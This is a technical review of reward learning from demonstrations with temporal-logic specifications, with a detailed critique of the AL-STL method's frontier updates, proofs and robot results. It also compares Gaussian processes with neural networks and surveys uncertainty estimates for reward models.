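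An excessive λ could make the best possible result harder to reach. With three specifications and λ = 0.9, a policy that goes from (−1, −1, −1) to (−1, 2, −1) has learned part of the task, but its PGA falls by 2.4. The best possible result would not change if a policy could fully satisfy every specification, since equal scores of Δ always give the highest PGA.

PGA also gives safety rules no priority. An earlier example included a recording that clipped an obstacle and then arrived quickly, with scores of (−0.2, 0.9, 0.9), and a safe one with narrow margins and scores of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Their PGAs are 1.6 − 2.2λ and 0.3. The safe recording ranks first only if λ is above 0.59, but with three specifications, PGA rewards every improvement only if λ is below 0.5, so no single value of λ does both. A designer could avoid this by comparing trajectories on the hard specifications first and using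 PGA only to break ties.

PGA can conflict with the reward labels, which come from the weighted totals. Suppose the frontier contains the trajectories with scores (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1). PeGLearn ranks the specifications by their average scores, which gives the first a weight of 0.665, the third 0.245 and the second 0.090. The totals are therefore 2.24 for (3, 0, 1) and 1.67 for (2, 1, 1), and scaling by rank doubles the labels of the (3, 0, 1) trajectory. The learned reward is thus higher for the less balanced trajectory, while PGA favours the other, and the policy trains on both signals.

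### Updating the frontier

Puranic and colleagues describe two main ways to update the frontier F from the candidate set C. The strategic merge summarises the PGAs in each set by one statistic, which can be the minimum, the maximum or the mean. If the candidate statistic Ĉ is higher than the frontier statistic F̂, the new frontier is

F ← {τ in F or C with PGA(τ) > F̂}

Otherwise the frontier does not change. Complete replacement instead discards the old frontier and keeps the candidates:

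F ← C

Suppose the frontier has PGAs of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and the candidates have 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | PGAs in the new frontier | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Merge using the minimum | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.86 |
| Merge using the mean | 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 | 1.10 |
| Merge using the maximum | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| Complete replacement | 0.4, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.90 |

The maximum gives the highest mean but leaves only one trajectory for fitting the reward, while the minimum keeps the most data. In practice the sets have a size limit, and the merge keeps the trajectories with the highest PGAs.

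Puranic and colleagues used complete replacement for every robot task except the door. One replacement removes all the demonstrations, so the reward then depends entirely on the policy's own attempts. This is risky for the cube task, whose specifications do not cover reaching or grasping. If the first policy has not learned to grasp, replacement removes the only examples of grasping from the frontier. A merge would keep a successful demonstration until better attempts displaced it, which seems a better default with only five demonstrations.

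Refitting also makes PeGLearn's specification weights reflect the policy's average scores instead of the demonstrators'. If the policy averages 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for safety, the next reward gives speed a weight of 0.73 and safety 0.27, even though safety needs more attention. PGA works against this by putting its largest multiplier on the lowest score.

The weights did become equal in some experiments. On the FrozenLake grids, which have three specifications, all weights converged to 1/3. They also became equal when a surgical robot learned to reach a needle, but not when the Panda arm learned to reach a target. Puranic and colleagues attribute the unequal weights to the Panda task's looser success threshold.

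Scaling by rank becomes harder to justify as the policy improves. Suppose five attempts have totals from 0.90 to 0.94 in steps of 0.01. Multiplying by ranks 1 to 5 gives final labels of 0.90, 1.82, 2.76, 3.72 and 4.70. The best attempt's total is only about 4% higher than the worst's, but its final label is more than five times as high. Every episode in these tasks has a new random target, so the best attempt may have scored higher only because its target was closer to the arm. With 20 trajectories, the multipliers would range from 1 to 20. Using the totals without ranks would avoid this problem once the attempts are nearly equal.

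### The improvement proof

Puranic and colleagues prove their improvement result for the merge that uses the mean. Let k = Ĉ − F̂, which is positive whenever the frontier changes. Combining the two sets gives a mean PGA of

F̂ + |C|k / (|F| + |C|)

where |F| and |C| are the numbers of trajectories. The merge then removes the l trajectories whose PGA is at most F̂, which raises the mean to at least

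F̂ + |C|k / (|F| + |C| − l)

In the example above, F̂ is 0.6, k is 0.3 and the merge removes three trajectories. The formula guarantees a mean of 0.90, and the actual mean is 1.10.

The result is correct, but it has a shorter proof. Every trajectory that is kept has a PGA above the old mean, so the new mean must also be above it. The same proof would work for any score, including random numbers.

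The proof by Puranic and colleagues concerns only the trajectories in the frontier, so it does not establish their conclusion that the algorithm improves the policy and the reward in each cycle. If the policy never changes and the PGA of its attempts varies by chance, five new attempts will have a higher mean PGA than five old ones about half the time, and the merge will then raise the frontier's mean. The frontier can therefore keep improving over several cycles while the policy stays the same.

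The next policy improves only if three more conditions hold. First, the regression has to produce a reward whose best policy behaves at least as well as the frontier, which fitting the labels does not guarantee. Second, reinforcement learning has to find that policy or one close to it. Third, the new policy's typical attempts have to be better than the old policy's, even though the frontier contains only selected attempts.

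The proof assumes that the specifications accurately represent the task, that at least one demonstration satisfies all of them, and that the agent keeps exploring enough to cover the environment. The calculation uses none of these assumptions. They would help with the missing steps but are not sufficient, because even unlimited exploration only finds the best policy for the learned reward, which may not be the policy that best satisfies the specifications.

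If a cycle produces a worse policy, the strategic merge keeps that policy's attempts from lowering the frontier's mean. Complete replacement can lower the mean unless the program first checks that the candidates' mean is higher. Puranic and colleagues treat replacement as a special case of the proof, which requires that condition.

The algorithm also returns the policy from the last cycle, which may not be the best one. It could instead save each cycle's policy, test all of them on new attempts and return the one with the highest mean PGA.

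Puranic and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier may never reach the maximum of nΔ, for example because specifications conflict. A mean that keeps rising but cannot exceed a fixed limit must converge, possibly to a value well below that limit.

### Results on robot tasks

All six robot experiments were simulations with five demonstrations each. The table combines results from the 2023 paper, its published version and the dissertation.

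| Task | Reward model | Successful demonstrations | Training steps | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda arm reaches a target | Network | Not reported | 200,000 | Over 99% |
| Surgical robot reaches a needle | Network | Not reported | 250,000 | Over 99% |
| Panda arm places a cube | Gaussian process | 4 of 5 | 10 million | 96% |
| Panda arm opens a door | Network | 3 of 5 | 5 million | 100% |
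| Mobile robot reaches a goal among hazards | Network | Not reported | 5 million | 98% |
| Mobile robot with an arm closes a drawer | Network | 4 of 5 | 10 million | 100% |

Each test used 100 trials, 20 for each of five random seeds. For the cube, 96 successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 90% and 98%. This range accounts only for chance variation among test trials. A second training run could produce a better or worse policy, and Puranic and colleagues report repeated training only for the two reaching tasks.

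Only the cube task uses a Gaussian process, and no task has results for both models. The tasks also use different training algorithms, so these results give no reason to prefer either model.

A robot could count as successful in the table and still violate some specifications. The mobile robot reached its goal in 98% of trials, but Puranic and colleagues report a mean cost of 28% for entering hazards. They note that even the best policy may be unable to avoid every hazard, because the hazards, goal and robot start in random places in the navigation task. For the drawer task, the mean cost was 19%. Both results were similar to those of policies trained on expert-written rewards, which is good evidence that AL-STL can replace such a reward once it has the demonstrations.

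In the door, navigation and drawer tasks, the specification's time limit equals the maximum episode length, so no attempt can exceed it. The cube specification allows 50 steps, and *panda-gym* (Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the cube and Panda reaching simulations, also sets the episode length to 50 steps. The time score can still favour faster attempts if the recording stops on success, but an attempt can fail only the placement specification.

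The Panda reaching specification is lenient too. It requires the gripper to come within 0.2 of the target, or 20 cm if the unit is metres, while panda-gym's success test requires 5 cm. Targets lie in a cube with sides of 30 cm. If the gripper starts in the middle of that cube, it satisfies the specification for about 92% of targets before the arm moves.

Several of these tasks can also be solved without demonstrations. On the Panda reaching task, Gallouédec and colleagues reached 100% success after 10,000 steps, a twentieth of the number AL-STL used. They used a reward of 0 at the target and −1 elsewhere, together with hindsight experience replay (HER). When an attempt ends in the wrong place, HER stores it again as if that place had been the target, so failures also provide examples of success. The robosuite benchmark, which supplies the door task, describes it as one of its easiest, and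 plain SAC solves it.

The cube comparison is the most informative because AL-STL also used TQC and HER there. He and colleagues trained TQC from scratch on obstacle-free cube placing and reached an average success rate of 98% over three runs of one million steps. AL-STL reached 96% after ten million steps, though its success rate was already high after three of its five cycles, or about six million steps. Stable Baselines3's *TQC Agent playing PandaPickAndPlace-v1* is a public policy trained for one million steps with the same network size, batch size, learning rate and discount factor as AL-STL. Its average return is −12.9, so the cube was away from the target for about 13 of the 50 steps on average.

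These policies trained on rewards from the benchmarks, which AL-STL does not receive. The difference is small for the cube, because the specification uses the same 5 cm threshold as the simulator's success test. Anyone who can write the specification can also write a reward of 0 or −1. There is no evidence that demonstrations and regression are worth the extra work on this task. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm seems to matter more. In He and colleagues' experiments, three other algorithms succeeded in 16% to 43% of attempts on the same task.

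HER needs a new reward for each altered attempt, because the attempt has a new target. Puranic and colleagues do not say whether the learned model or the simulator's own success test supplied that reward. If the success test did, the policy trained partly on the true task reward.

Optimising PGA during training also makes it difficult to tell how much the learned reward contributed. Puranic and colleagues add PGA either to the episode's return or to the objective that updates the policy, but they do not report its weight. For the cube, the highest PGA is 6, and the learned reward can reach 3 at every step. If PGA is added once, at the last of 50 steps, and the discount factor is 0.95, it contributes at most 0.49 to the return at the start, while the learned reward can contribute as much as 55. PGA would then have little influence on the early part of an episode, but a larger weight or a separate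 term in the objective could change this.

To measure how much regression contributes, they would need to train one policy on the learned reward alone, another on PGA alone and a third on the simulator's simple reward, all for the same number of steps. They do not report these comparisons.

Another reason for caution is that the demonstrations came from agents trained on dense rewards written by experts. The exception is FrozenLake, where the researchers made five demonstrations of varying quality by hand and the final policies always succeeded. But the FrozenLake grids are small, have no random transitions, and need no regression.

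Puranic and colleagues also report that the cube policy learned behaviour the demonstrations did not show. It picked the cube up when the target was in the air but pushed or dragged it when the target was on the table. They take this as a sign that exploration and PGA can lead to acceptable new behaviour. The specification favours any quick way of getting the cube to the target, but so does the simulator's simple reward, so a policy trained without demonstrations could also have learned to push the cube.

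## How much data each model needs

With a handful of demonstrations and a reward that changes smoothly, a Gaussian process usually learns a usable reward from less data than a neural network. The network performs as well once there is more data, and it can perform better when the reward depends on a combination of many inputs. This evidence comes from IRL and from tasks where the agent receives a single score at the end, not from the STL work.

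### Objectworld and binaryworld

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) compared a neural network with GPIRL, the Gaussian process method of Levine and colleagues. Both methods infer the reward from the demonstrator's choices under a maximum-entropy model, so they differ mainly in the function that represents the reward. The network had two hidden layers of ReLU units.

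One test was objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects placed at random. A cell within 3 cells of an object of colour 1 has a positive reward if it is also within 2 cells of an object of colour 2, and a negative reward otherwise. All other cells have zero reward. The inputs are either the distances to the nearest object of each colour or yes-or-no values for whether each distance is below a threshold. The demonstrations followed the optimal policy, except that 30% of the actions were random.

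Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the expected value difference on the demonstrated map and on new random maps. This difference is the true value of the best possible policy minus the true value of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. If the best policy would collect 20 and the policy optimal for the learned reward would collect 17, the difference is 3.

GPIRL learned a good model from few demonstrations. The network needed more to match it with either kind of input, although Wulfmeier and colleagues call the difference slight. They also added colours that had no effect on the reward. Both methods still performed well with these distractors, but the network overfitted very slightly more as their number grew.

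In binaryworld, the reward depends on whether four or five of the nine dots in a cell's neighbourhood are blue. The network clearly outperformed GPIRL on this task, reconstructing the reward map with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations. GPIRL recovered the reward for some of the neighbourhoods it had seen but was inaccurate on new ones, so it needed far more demonstrations to cover the 512 (2⁹) possible neighbourhoods.

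A network can represent this reward very compactly. If n is the number of blue dots and g is the ReLU function, the reward is exactly

f(n) = g(n − 3) − 3g(n − 4) + 3g(n − 5) − g(n − 6)

which takes four hidden units that all add up the same nine inputs. Every demonstrated neighbourhood helps to determine the same few weights. An RBF kernel on the raw colours has no such shared structure.

Jin and colleagues solved this problem by stacking Gaussian processes, and they argue that most deep models need too much data to be practical for IRL. The binaryworld result is evidence against that claim, at least for small networks with well-chosen inputs. But when Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer network only the raw contents of each cell, so that it had to learn the spatial features, it needed more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

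The network also predicts rewards faster than GPIRL, especially for complicated rewards, because GPIRL needs more inducing points for them. Wulfmeier and colleagues consider this speed more important than the extra data the network needs, because robots can collect data on their own. That is reasonable when the robot's own attempts can serve as training data, but the robot's ability to collect data doesn't help if a person has to provide every demonstration.

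### Rewards inferred from a final score

In many tasks the agent receives one number at the end of an attempt, and the reward model must estimate each step's contribution from it. This is harder than regression on STL labels, where the ramp gives a target for every state.

When each score is the sum of the state rewards along a trajectory, a Gaussian process can compute the exact posterior over those rewards, because a sum of jointly Gaussian rewards is also Gaussian. Suppose one trajectory visits states A and B and scores 1, while another visits A and C and scores 0. If the three rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scores have no noise, the most probable rewards are 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and −1/3 for C. Infinitely many other values fit both scores, such as 1, 0 and −1, but these have the smallest sum of squares, which makes them the most probable under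 the prior. A network trained on the same two scores could reach a different solution, depending on its starting weights.

*Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent* (2019) introduced a Gaussian process method for this problem and tested it on a grid world and eight Atari games. In seven of these nine environments, a policy trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as one trained on the true immediate rewards. It also did significantly better than a policy that received only the final score.

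Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, InferNet, and compared the two. InferNet predicts a reward for each state and action, and is trained to make these predictions add up to the final score. They tested both models on randomly generated trajectories in a 14 × 7 grid with five rewards of +1 and four of −1.

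With 100 or more trajectories, the network's rewards were consistently closer to the true ones than the Gaussian process's, with a typical error of 0.13 compared with 0.15. This difference had no visible effect on the policies, since both methods needed about 150 trajectories to reach the optimal policy. With the true immediate rewards, 10 trajectories were enough.

When Sanz Ausin and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each reward, the errors rose to 0.2 for the network and 0.5 for the Gaussian process. The shortest route across the grid takes 19 moves, so the noise in a final score has a standard deviation of at least 1.3, more than any single reward. An error of 0.5 is still surprisingly high, because predicting 0 everywhere would give an error of only 0.3 if the trajectories visited all cells equally often. A Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 and a suitable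 noise variance should move towards that prediction as the noise grows. The Gaussian process's settings may therefore have caused the high error, so the result is weak evidence that networks handle noise better in general.

The two methods differ more clearly in computation. The Gaussian process's computation grew with the cube of the number of data points, as is usual, and it needed the whole dataset before it could infer anything. InferNet's training time grew far more slowly, and it could learn while the policy was still collecting data. Sanz Ausin and colleagues therefore ran it on 40 Atari games. Policies trained on its inferred rewards beat those trained on the final score in 32 games, and matched or beat those trained on the true rewards in 8. These 8 of 40 are not comparable with the Gaussian process's 7 of 9, because the two papers used different sets of games and Sanz Ausin and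 colleagues did not run the Gaussian process on theirs.

They also used both models to learn treatment policies from records of 5,928 hospital visits, half of which involved septic shock. Shock was least common among patients whose treatment mostly matched the network-based policy. The trend was similar but less steady for the Gaussian process policy. This is weak evidence that following either policy would prevent shock, since doctors treat sicker patients differently, and a policy could agree with doctors mainly on the easy cases.

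### Combining the two models

More recent work often combines neural networks with Gaussian processes. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) uses a network for the prior mean and an RBF kernel for the covariance. The method was tested on four simulated bodies that learn to move from a single score per attempt. Over five runs per task, it consistently outperformed RRD, a network method that estimates the total score from random samples of 64 steps. The improvement was largest for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

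For each step, Xiao and Yu compute a target by subtracting the predicted rewards of all other steps from the final score. The difference between target and prediction is the final score minus the sum of all predictions, so it is the same at every step. The kernel only determines how strongly this shared error corrects each step's prediction.

If a trajectory has three steps, two in nearly the same state and one far away, then with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the two similar steps get weights of 0.50 each and the distant one gets 0.99. A long pause in one state therefore counts as roughly one step, whereas ordinary squared error would correct that state many times. This weighting could make learning more efficient, but the policy trains on the network's output alone, so it doesn't use the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

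The most informative comparison would be with the same network without the kernel. Xiao and Yu show that this network is a special case of their method but do not test it separately. An initial length scale of 0.1 comes close, since it makes most correlations nearly zero. HalfCheetah results were best with an initial length scale of 10, which suggests that the correlations helped on that task. On Hopper and Swimmer, no initial length scale was clearly best. The RBF kernel was best on three tasks and worst on Walker2d, where kernels that allow more abrupt changes did better.

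The selection of tasks probably favours the method. In *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, Xiao and Jiao (2025) tested an earlier version of the method without a kernel and measured the correlation between consecutive rewards. It was between 0.54 and 0.92 on the four tasks that Xiao and Yu later used, but 0.01 and 0.02 on two robot-arm tasks. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that a model of such correlations does not suit every environment. But HalfCheetah had the lowest correlation of the four tasks and the most striking improvement, so correlation alone does not predict how much a kernel will help.

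STL labels are a special case because the ramp makes consecutive labels similar in any task. This smoothness should suit a Gaussian process, even with a robot arm, except around isolated penalties. It also helps neural networks. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) theoretically analyzes fully connected networks that learn from people's preferences, and relates their accuracy to their depth and width and to the smoothness of the true reward.

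Other recent tests leave out Gaussian processes. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares its method only with four other ways of estimating uncertainty in neural reward models. It mentions that Gaussian processes have succeeded in lower-dimensional problems.

### The demonstration counts in the STL papers

Puranic reports large savings over maximum causal entropy IRL:

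| Task | Demonstrations for IRL | Demonstrations for Puranic's method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| 4 × 4 FrozenLake | 150 | 4 |
| 8 × 8 FrozenLake | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

In all five tasks, the method stores a reward for each cell of a grid, so none of this reduction in data comes from regression. For Mountain Car, Puranic divided the states into 50 × 50 cells.

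The IRL counts are also imprecise. For the 5 × 5 grid without random moves, the dissertation gives 70 demonstrations in the table, at least 60 in the text, and 50 and over 40 in figure captions. With random moves, it gives about 300. For the larger FrozenLake, the text gives over 1,000, apparently also with random moves. Puranic judged the rewards by comparing plots with the true reward and set no numerical threshold for success, which may explain the variation. His method used at most four demonstrations on the 5 × 5 grid, so by any of these counts IRL used at least ten times as many.

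Much of the difference comes from how Puranic set up IRL. It learned a separate reward for each cell, so its demonstrations had to cover the whole grid. He acknowledges that IRL needs suitable features on maps with scattered obstacles. With three features, "obstacle", "goal" and "other", a linear reward would have 3 unknown values instead of 25 or 64, and IRL would probably need far fewer demonstrations.

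The IRL demonstrations were also all optimal or nearly optimal, while Puranic's sets included failures. In one 5 × 5 grid, IRL inferred a positive reward for an obstacle from 300 optimal demonstrations, whereas Puranic's method gave it a negative one. His rules normally give a cell a negative label only if a violation was recorded in that cell or next to it. This is an advantage of specifications, because a single labelled collision can be more informative about an obstacle than hundreds of routes around it.

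The specifications contribute a lot of other information. Puranic set the time limit on the grid by running a breadth-first search from the start to the goal. If that search avoids obstacles, it also returns a shortest safe route, so nobody needs to demonstrate one. Safety monitoring during training can also keep the policy away from obstacles that have no negative label.

His method also needs practice in the environment, between 3,000 and 10,000 episodes on the deterministic grids. The FrozenLake demonstrations came from agents that had already learned the task, which took further episodes. IRL instead uses a model of the transitions to solve the decision problem. The two methods in the table therefore get most of their information from different sources, and demonstrations are only part of what each method requires.

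Mountain Car is the fairest of these comparisons because both methods obtained very similar rewards. It also showed the smallest saving in data. In a task with two goals, IRL failed even with 300 demonstrations. More data would not have helped because the task depends on history.

For the robot tasks, Puranic and colleagues compare AL-STL's five demonstrations with numbers from other papers:

| Task | AL-STL | IRL | Imitation learning |
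|---|---|---|---|
| Panda arm reaches a target | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Surgical robot reaches a needle | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Panda arm places a cube | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Panda arm opens a door | 5 | 16 | 100 |

Most of these figures are the numbers of demonstrations other researchers used, which may be more than their methods needed. Using 50 demonstrations for the reaching task does not show that 5 would have been too few. The evidence is better for the needle task, where success dropped drastically when the earlier method had only 10. For the cube and the door, the IRL method is OPIRL, which used between 4 and 16 demonstrations. At the lower end of that range, it used fewer than AL-STL. Puranic and colleagues list only the 16, although they mention that OPIRL learned less stably with 4 on the door task.

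AL-STL's reward model also learns from far more than five trajectories. On the cube task, training runs for five cycles of five new attempts, which adds 20 labelled trajectories before the last refit. On the door task, up to 480 attempts are candidates for inclusion in the data. The specifications label all of these automatically, so extra data requires only simulator time. The cube policy trained for the equivalent of 200,000 full-length attempts.

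Regression is still necessary in these tasks because the states are continuous, but any reasonable regression model might do equally well. Puranic and colleagues never ran a neural network and a Gaussian process on the same task.

### A fair test

An experiment to isolate the effect of the model would have to keep everything else the same. The cube task is a good starting point. The researchers could record 50 demonstrations and draw random sets of 2, 5, 10 and 20 from them. They would label each set once and fit both models to the same labels and the same normalised inputs. They should measure the amount of data in demonstrations, not labelled states, because recording states twice as often doubles the labels while adding almost no information.

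The reward should then stay fixed while the policy trains, and PGA should be left out. Refitting the reward would give the models different data as soon as their policies diverged, and PGA would add a training signal unrelated to regression. Both policies would use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and number of steps.

A fair comparison also requires tuning both models with similar computing budgets. Researchers can choose the Gaussian process's kernel settings by marginal likelihood, and the network's size and weight decay by holding out whole demonstrations. With only two demonstrations, holding one out leaves just one for training, and the comparison should count this as a disadvantage of the network. A difference in the models' default predictions, by contrast, could make the comparison unfair. If the Gaussian process returns to a low prior mean far from the data and the network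 doesn't, the designer's choice of default may decide the outcome. Fitting both models to the difference between the labels and the same default function would reduce this problem, although the network could still extrapolate away from the default.

Two simple controls would show whether the task is difficult enough. One policy could train on the label of the nearest demonstrated state, and another on the specifications alone. If either did as well as the policies trained on the fitted models, the task would be a poor test of regression.

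Comparing success rates takes many trials. If one policy succeeds in 96% of 100 trials and the other in 90%, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. Detecting a true difference this large with 80% probability takes about 280 trials per model, but the result would still apply only to those two trained policies. To compare the models themselves, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with new sets of demonstrations and treat each set as one observation. They could also check whether each learned reward ranks the policies' attempts in the same order as the robustness scores, which would reveal differences that don't show up in success rates.

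The comparison would need more than one task, because objectworld and binaryworld gave opposite results. The cube should favour the Gaussian process when there are few demonstrations, and a task whose reward depends on a count or another combination of inputs should favour the network. The mobile robot, with 56 state components, would test whether the kernel still works with that many inputs. For each task, the most useful result would be the number of demonstrations at which the network starts to outperform the Gaussian process, if it does.

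## Estimating uncertainty and using it to choose queries

A reward model trained on only a few demonstrations has little evidence about the reward in most states, so it helps to know which of its predictions are uncertain. A Gaussian process computes a variance for every prediction, and several methods produce a similar estimate for a neural network. When people supply the labels, a program can use these estimates to choose which attempts they label.

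### Label noise and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain because labels for the same state disagree (aleatoric uncertainty) or because there are few labels nearby (epistemic uncertainty). If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward function, the variance of a new label y in state s is the sum of the two:

Var(y | s) = Var_θ(E[y | s, θ]) + E_θ(Var(y | s, θ))

The first term measures how much predictions vary across the plausible reward functions, and the second is the average variance of the label noise under those functions. Suppose three equally plausible functions predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a noise variance of 0.04. The first term is 0.06 and the second is 0.04. More labels in this state would shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second unchanged. In a Gaussian process, the posterior variance v(s) is the first term and σ_n² is the second.

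Labels computed from specifications contain no random noise, but they can appear noisy if the model lacks a relevant input. In the earlier corridor example, a model that receives only the robot's position fits the conflicting labels of +0.6 and −0.4 as noise with a variance of 0.25. A high noise estimate is therefore a reason to check for missing inputs before collecting more data.

People's choices between two attempts are noisy, since someone who finds the attempts about equally good may pick either. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for the reward models used to train language models, makes the common assumption that all the randomness is in the choice. Under this assumption, the reward is a fixed function, and any uncertainty about it comes from lack of data.

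### Variances for neural networks

The simplest method is an ensemble of K networks with different starting weights. Their mean is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty:

u(s) = √( [(f₁(s) − f̄(s))² + … + (f_K(s) − f̄(s))²] / (K − 1) )

Two networks in the earlier road example fit the ten labels exactly, but at position 20 they predicted 1.62 and 0.02. As an ensemble, they predict 0.82 there with a standard deviation of 1.13, a clear sign that the prediction is unreliable.

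The warning disappears if all the networks make the same mistake. With ordinary weight decay, every network in the ensemble would return about 1.62 at position 20, so the standard deviation would be close to zero. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* instead use a penalty that pulls each network's weights towards their own random starting values, which preserves the differences between the networks.

Ensembles trained on comparisons need another correction, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. If one network gives two attempts rewards of 1 and 2 and another gives them 5 and 6, they make the same prediction about the comparison, but the standard deviation of their rewards for each attempt is 2.8. *RewardUQ* uses a second penalty to keep the rewards centred on zero. Regression on reward labels doesn't have this problem, because the labels fix the level.

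Dropout can estimate uncertainty with only one trained network. During training, it sets each unit's output in a layer to zero with some probability and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. If dropout stays on at prediction time, repeated predictions for the same state differ, and their standard deviation serves as the uncertainty estimate.

This standard deviation depends mainly on the dropout rate and the size of the units' outputs, and only indirectly on how close the labels are. If 100 units contribute equally to the reward on the road, and each drops out with probability 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.3% of the predicted reward. A designer would hardly notice the difference between a standard deviation of 0.027 at position 10, which has a label, and one of 0.054 at position 20, which is far beyond the last label.

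A Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values, and treats weights as uncertain if they can move far with little effect on the fit. Covering all 21,101 parameters of Puranic's driving network would require a matrix with 445 million entries. Covering only the last layer, which has 201 parameters, reduces the matrix to about 40,000 entries.

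Let z(s) be the outputs of the last hidden layer, with a 1 added for the bias, so that the reward is θᵀz(s). For squared error, the last-layer approximation is

H = (1/σ_n²) · [z(s₁)z(s₁)ᵀ + … + z(sₙ)z(sₙ)ᵀ] + λI

u(s) = √( z(s)ᵀ H⁻¹ z(s) )

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ on each weight. With the earlier layers fixed, this is exactly a Gaussian process with the kernel z(s)ᵀz(s′)/λ. The designer chooses an RBF kernel in advance, whereas here the network learns the kernel from the labels.

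The standard deviation depends heavily on the features z. Suppose the road network has one hidden unit, g(x), and no bias, with σ_n² = 0.01 and λ = 1. The ten labelled positions give H = 38,501, so the standard deviation is x divided by 196. At position 20 the prediction is 1.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is far too small. Adding the unit g(x − 12), which outputs zero at all ten labelled positions, raises the standard deviation at position 20 to 8.0, even though the labels are the same.

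For comparisons, H uses the difference between the features of the two attempts, weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. The weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so a comparison with a predictable outcome adds little information. *RewardUQ* leaves out these weights, so H can be updated after each new comparison without recomputing the whole sum.

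The table compares the methods for n labels and a last layer with q parameters.

| Method | Fitting | Each prediction | Standard deviation far from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with an RBF kernel | Time grows with n³ | About n² operations | Returns to the prior value |
| Ensemble | K training runs | K network evaluations | Large only if the networks extrapolate differently |
| Dropout | One training run | K network evaluations | Follows the size of the units' outputs |
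| Last-layer Laplace | One training run and a q × q matrix | One evaluation and about q² operations | Depends on the learned features |

Only the Gaussian process behaves predictably far from the data, but its variance assumes that the kernel settings are right. In the earlier example with two labels, changing the length scale from 1 to 10 lowers the standard deviation at s = 5 from 1.00 to 0.36. Neither value includes uncertainty about the length scale.

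### How accurate the estimates are

A model is well calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Across 100 comparisons in which it gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer in about 80. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities.

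*RewardUQ* tests four methods on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The first is an ensemble of 20 small networks that share a language model's fixed internal features. The second is an ensemble of eight sets of small adjustments to the language model's weights. The third applies dropout before the final layer, and the fourth is the last-layer Laplace approximation. The second and third methods needed too many computing resources to run on models above 4 billion parameters. The training sets contain between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the test set is RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons.

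Each method gives an interval around the predicted reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The methods' ranking depends on a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = C_T / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − C_F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Here w is the share of predictions that are correct, C_T is the share that are confident and correct, and C_F is the share that are confident and wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and gets 5 confidently wrong, its score is 0.48 − 0.14 = 0.34.

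The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose language model, they did worse than the two methods that also adjust the language model's weights. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

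Calibration errors were mostly below 0.10, partly because the experimenters considered only settings with an error below 0.05 on their validation data. They also report a calibration error for the intervals, usually below 0.04. This error counts only observed frequencies that fall outside the stated bounds, so a model that always gives extremely wide intervals would get a perfect score. The interval error is therefore useful only alongside the share of confident predictions.

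The experiments do not include Gaussian processes, small robot models or any reinforcement learning, so the ranking of methods may not apply to a network with a few hidden layers and 250 labels. The dependence on features probably still applies. Five demonstrations give a small network little data for learning good features, which is a reason to distrust a variance computed from its last layer. An ensemble of complete networks seems a better default for robots because each network trains quickly.

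The width of the intervals also needs tuning. *RewardUQ* uses two standard deviations on each side for dropout and the ensemble of small networks, but only half a standard deviation for the Laplace approximation. A robot designer could hold out whole demonstrations and adjust the width until about 95% of the held-out labels fall inside the intervals, although five demonstrations provide only about five independent checks.

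Held-out demonstrations test the model only in states that demonstrators tend to visit. A program can also label the policy's own attempts, so the designer can check calibration in the states that the policy visits. With language models, a comparable test requires people to judge new answers.

### Errors that no variance reveals

If the specification contains a mistake, more data can reduce the Gaussian process's uncertainty about a wrong reward. For example, a designer might want the robot to stay 3 units from obstacles but type 0.3. A state 1 unit from an obstacle should then get a label of, say, −0.5, but the mistyped specification gives it +0.8 in every recording. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the Gaussian process's standard deviation at that state is 0.10 after one label and 0.01 after 100. After 100 labels, the intended label is 130 standard deviations from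 the prediction.

An ensemble has the same problem, since all its networks learn from the same labels. Performance-graph advantage doesn't help either, because it comes from the same faulty formula. When they define the task, Puranic and colleagues assume the problem doesn't arise, describing the specifications as "unambiguously expressing the tasks to be performed".

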